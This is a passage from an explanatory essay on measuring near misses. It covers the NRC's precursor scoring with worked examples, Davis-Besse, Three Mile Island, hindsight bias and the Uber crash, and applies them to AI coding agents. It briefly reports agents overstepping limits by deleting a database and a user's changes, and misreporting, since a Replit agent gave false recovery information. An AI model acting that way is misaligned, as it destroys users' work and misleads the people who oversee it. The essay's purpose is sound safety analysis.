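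Under this approach, Uber would have given more weight to the car on the sidewalk than to 25 rear-end collisions. A company that uses coding agents would investigate one destroyed set of changes before 100 syntax errors. Both companies would still count incidents, but they would count the ones that resemble the harm they want to prevent. The weakness is that reviewers must judge what could have happened, and two reviewers may imagine different circumstances. The radiologists who disagreed about which wrong answers were dangerous had a similar problem.

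### How the nuclear regulator scores a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this judgment by calculation. Since 1979 its Accident Sequence Precursor programme has examined events at nuclear plants that did not lead to disaster. For each event, analysts estimate the probability that it would have damaged the reactor's core. They call an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

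The analysts use a model of the plant that lists the safety systems, the ways each can fail, and the combinations of failures that would damage the core. In simplified form, the method has four steps:

1. Give everything that actually failed a failure probability of 1.
2. Give everything that worked its usual probability of failure, because it might not work next time.
3. Raise that probability for any equipment exposed to the same cause as the failure.
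4. Add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in core damage.

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. One of its two emergency generators doesn't start, but the other does, and nothing else goes wrong. A generator normally fails to start 3% of the time. If both fail, there is a 20% chance that power will not return before the batteries run out and the core overheats. The loss of grid power and the first generator's failure have already happened, so each counts as 1:

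probability of core damage = 1 × 1 × 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006

Now suppose inspectors find water in the fuel, and both generators use the same tank. They might raise the second generator's probability of failure from 3% to 30%, which raises the result from 0.006 to 0.06. The incident report would still list one failed generator and no damage, but the event would be rated ten times as serious because of what caused the failure.

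Analysts account for frequency when they add up the scores of events. Suppose that the plants in a region operate for a total of 100 reactor-years and have the storm event, scored at 0.006, and ten lesser events, scored at 0.0001 each. The total is 0.007, or about 7 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The lesser events make up ten of the 11 incidents but only a seventh of the estimated risk. This is the earlier sum of rate times severity, with the probability of a disaster in place of the damage done.

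In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The plant had been producing electricity throughout, so the danger could not be seen from its output. No accident occurred, but NRC analysts estimated that this and related faults had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over a year.

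### Warnings that came true

An earlier event at the same plant is strong evidence that experts can recognise a precursor before the accident happens. In 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. No damage followed, because the reactor was running at low power and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in a memo that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other conditions. Thirteen months after the memo, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

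The engineer's reasoning about the plant was right, and the absence of damage in 1977 was a poor measure of the danger. But the memo is famous because the accident happened. To judge how well such warnings predict accidents, we would also need to count the urgent memos that no accident followed. The NRC later estimated that the 1977 event had about a 7% chance of leading to core damage, but its analysts made that estimate after Three Mile Island, when they knew how such an event could end.

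Knowing the outcome changes how people judge what came before, an effect called hindsight bias. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments in which people read about an unfamiliar historical event and rated the probability of several possible outcomes. Those who were told that one outcome had occurred rated it as more probable than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. The same bias affects anyone who reads Miller's email or Lemkin's complaints today.

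Researchers could reduce the bias by hiding the outcomes. They could collect sessions in which an agent later destroyed something, cut each one off before the destructive action, and mix them with similar sessions that ended well. If reviewers identified the dangerous sessions more accurately than a forecast based on the agent's failure rate, that would be evidence of a usable warning in the content. The share of accidents in the mixture should match their real frequency, because false alarms can far outnumber correct warnings when accidents are rare.

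Even the nuclear programme's totals haven't been tested directly, since no American power reactor has suffered core damage since 1979. Its credibility rests on the parts of the calculation, because engineers have long records of how often generators, pumps and valves fail and understand how a reactor overheats when these stop working.

### What an agent's near miss would need

Researchers have no agreed model of this kind for language models, so they can't list the parts, give each a failure rate and calculate how the failures would combine. The same language model often plans an action, checks whether it is safe and reports the result, so a single fault can affect all three steps. On Replit, an agent that deleted a database also gave false information about recovering it. If an analyst had put the chance of a wrongful deletion at 1% and the chance of false recovery advice at 10%, multiplying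 them would put the chance of both at one in 1,000. That would be far too low if a single misunderstanding tends to cause both.

The safeguards around a model are easier to analyse. Suppose that early in 2018 an Uber analyst had found a trip on which the software failed to recognise someone crossing the road, and the person had jumped clear. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely. The main remaining safeguard was the operator. If she looked down 34% of the time, as on the fatal trip, there was roughly a one in three chance that nobody would react in time.

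After the crash, Volvo, which made the car, simulated what the factory-fitted braking would have done. The braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the others. Leaving it on would have cut the estimated chance of a collision from 34% to about 5% (0.34 × 3/20). This estimate is rough because it uses one operator's habits and a simulation that assumed ideal sensors. But Uber had videos of its operators and knew which safeguards it had removed, so it could have made a cruder estimate before the fatal crash.

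The same approach works for the PocketOS deletion. The token allowed the agent to delete everything and the old command had no delay, so both safeguards count as failed. Only Railway's backups remained. If such backups prove unusable 5% of the time, the event had a 5% chance of causing permanent loss. For a company without backups, the chance would be 100%, even though the model's transcript might be identical.

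An estimate for the model itself has to come from experiments, like the repeated trials suggested earlier for agent D. Unlike nuclear engineers, evaluators can restore the situation just before a near miss and rerun it hundreds of times. They could take the session in which Opus 4.6 destroyed a user's changes, put it in a sandbox with a copy of a live database, and count how often the agent deletes something unrecoverable.
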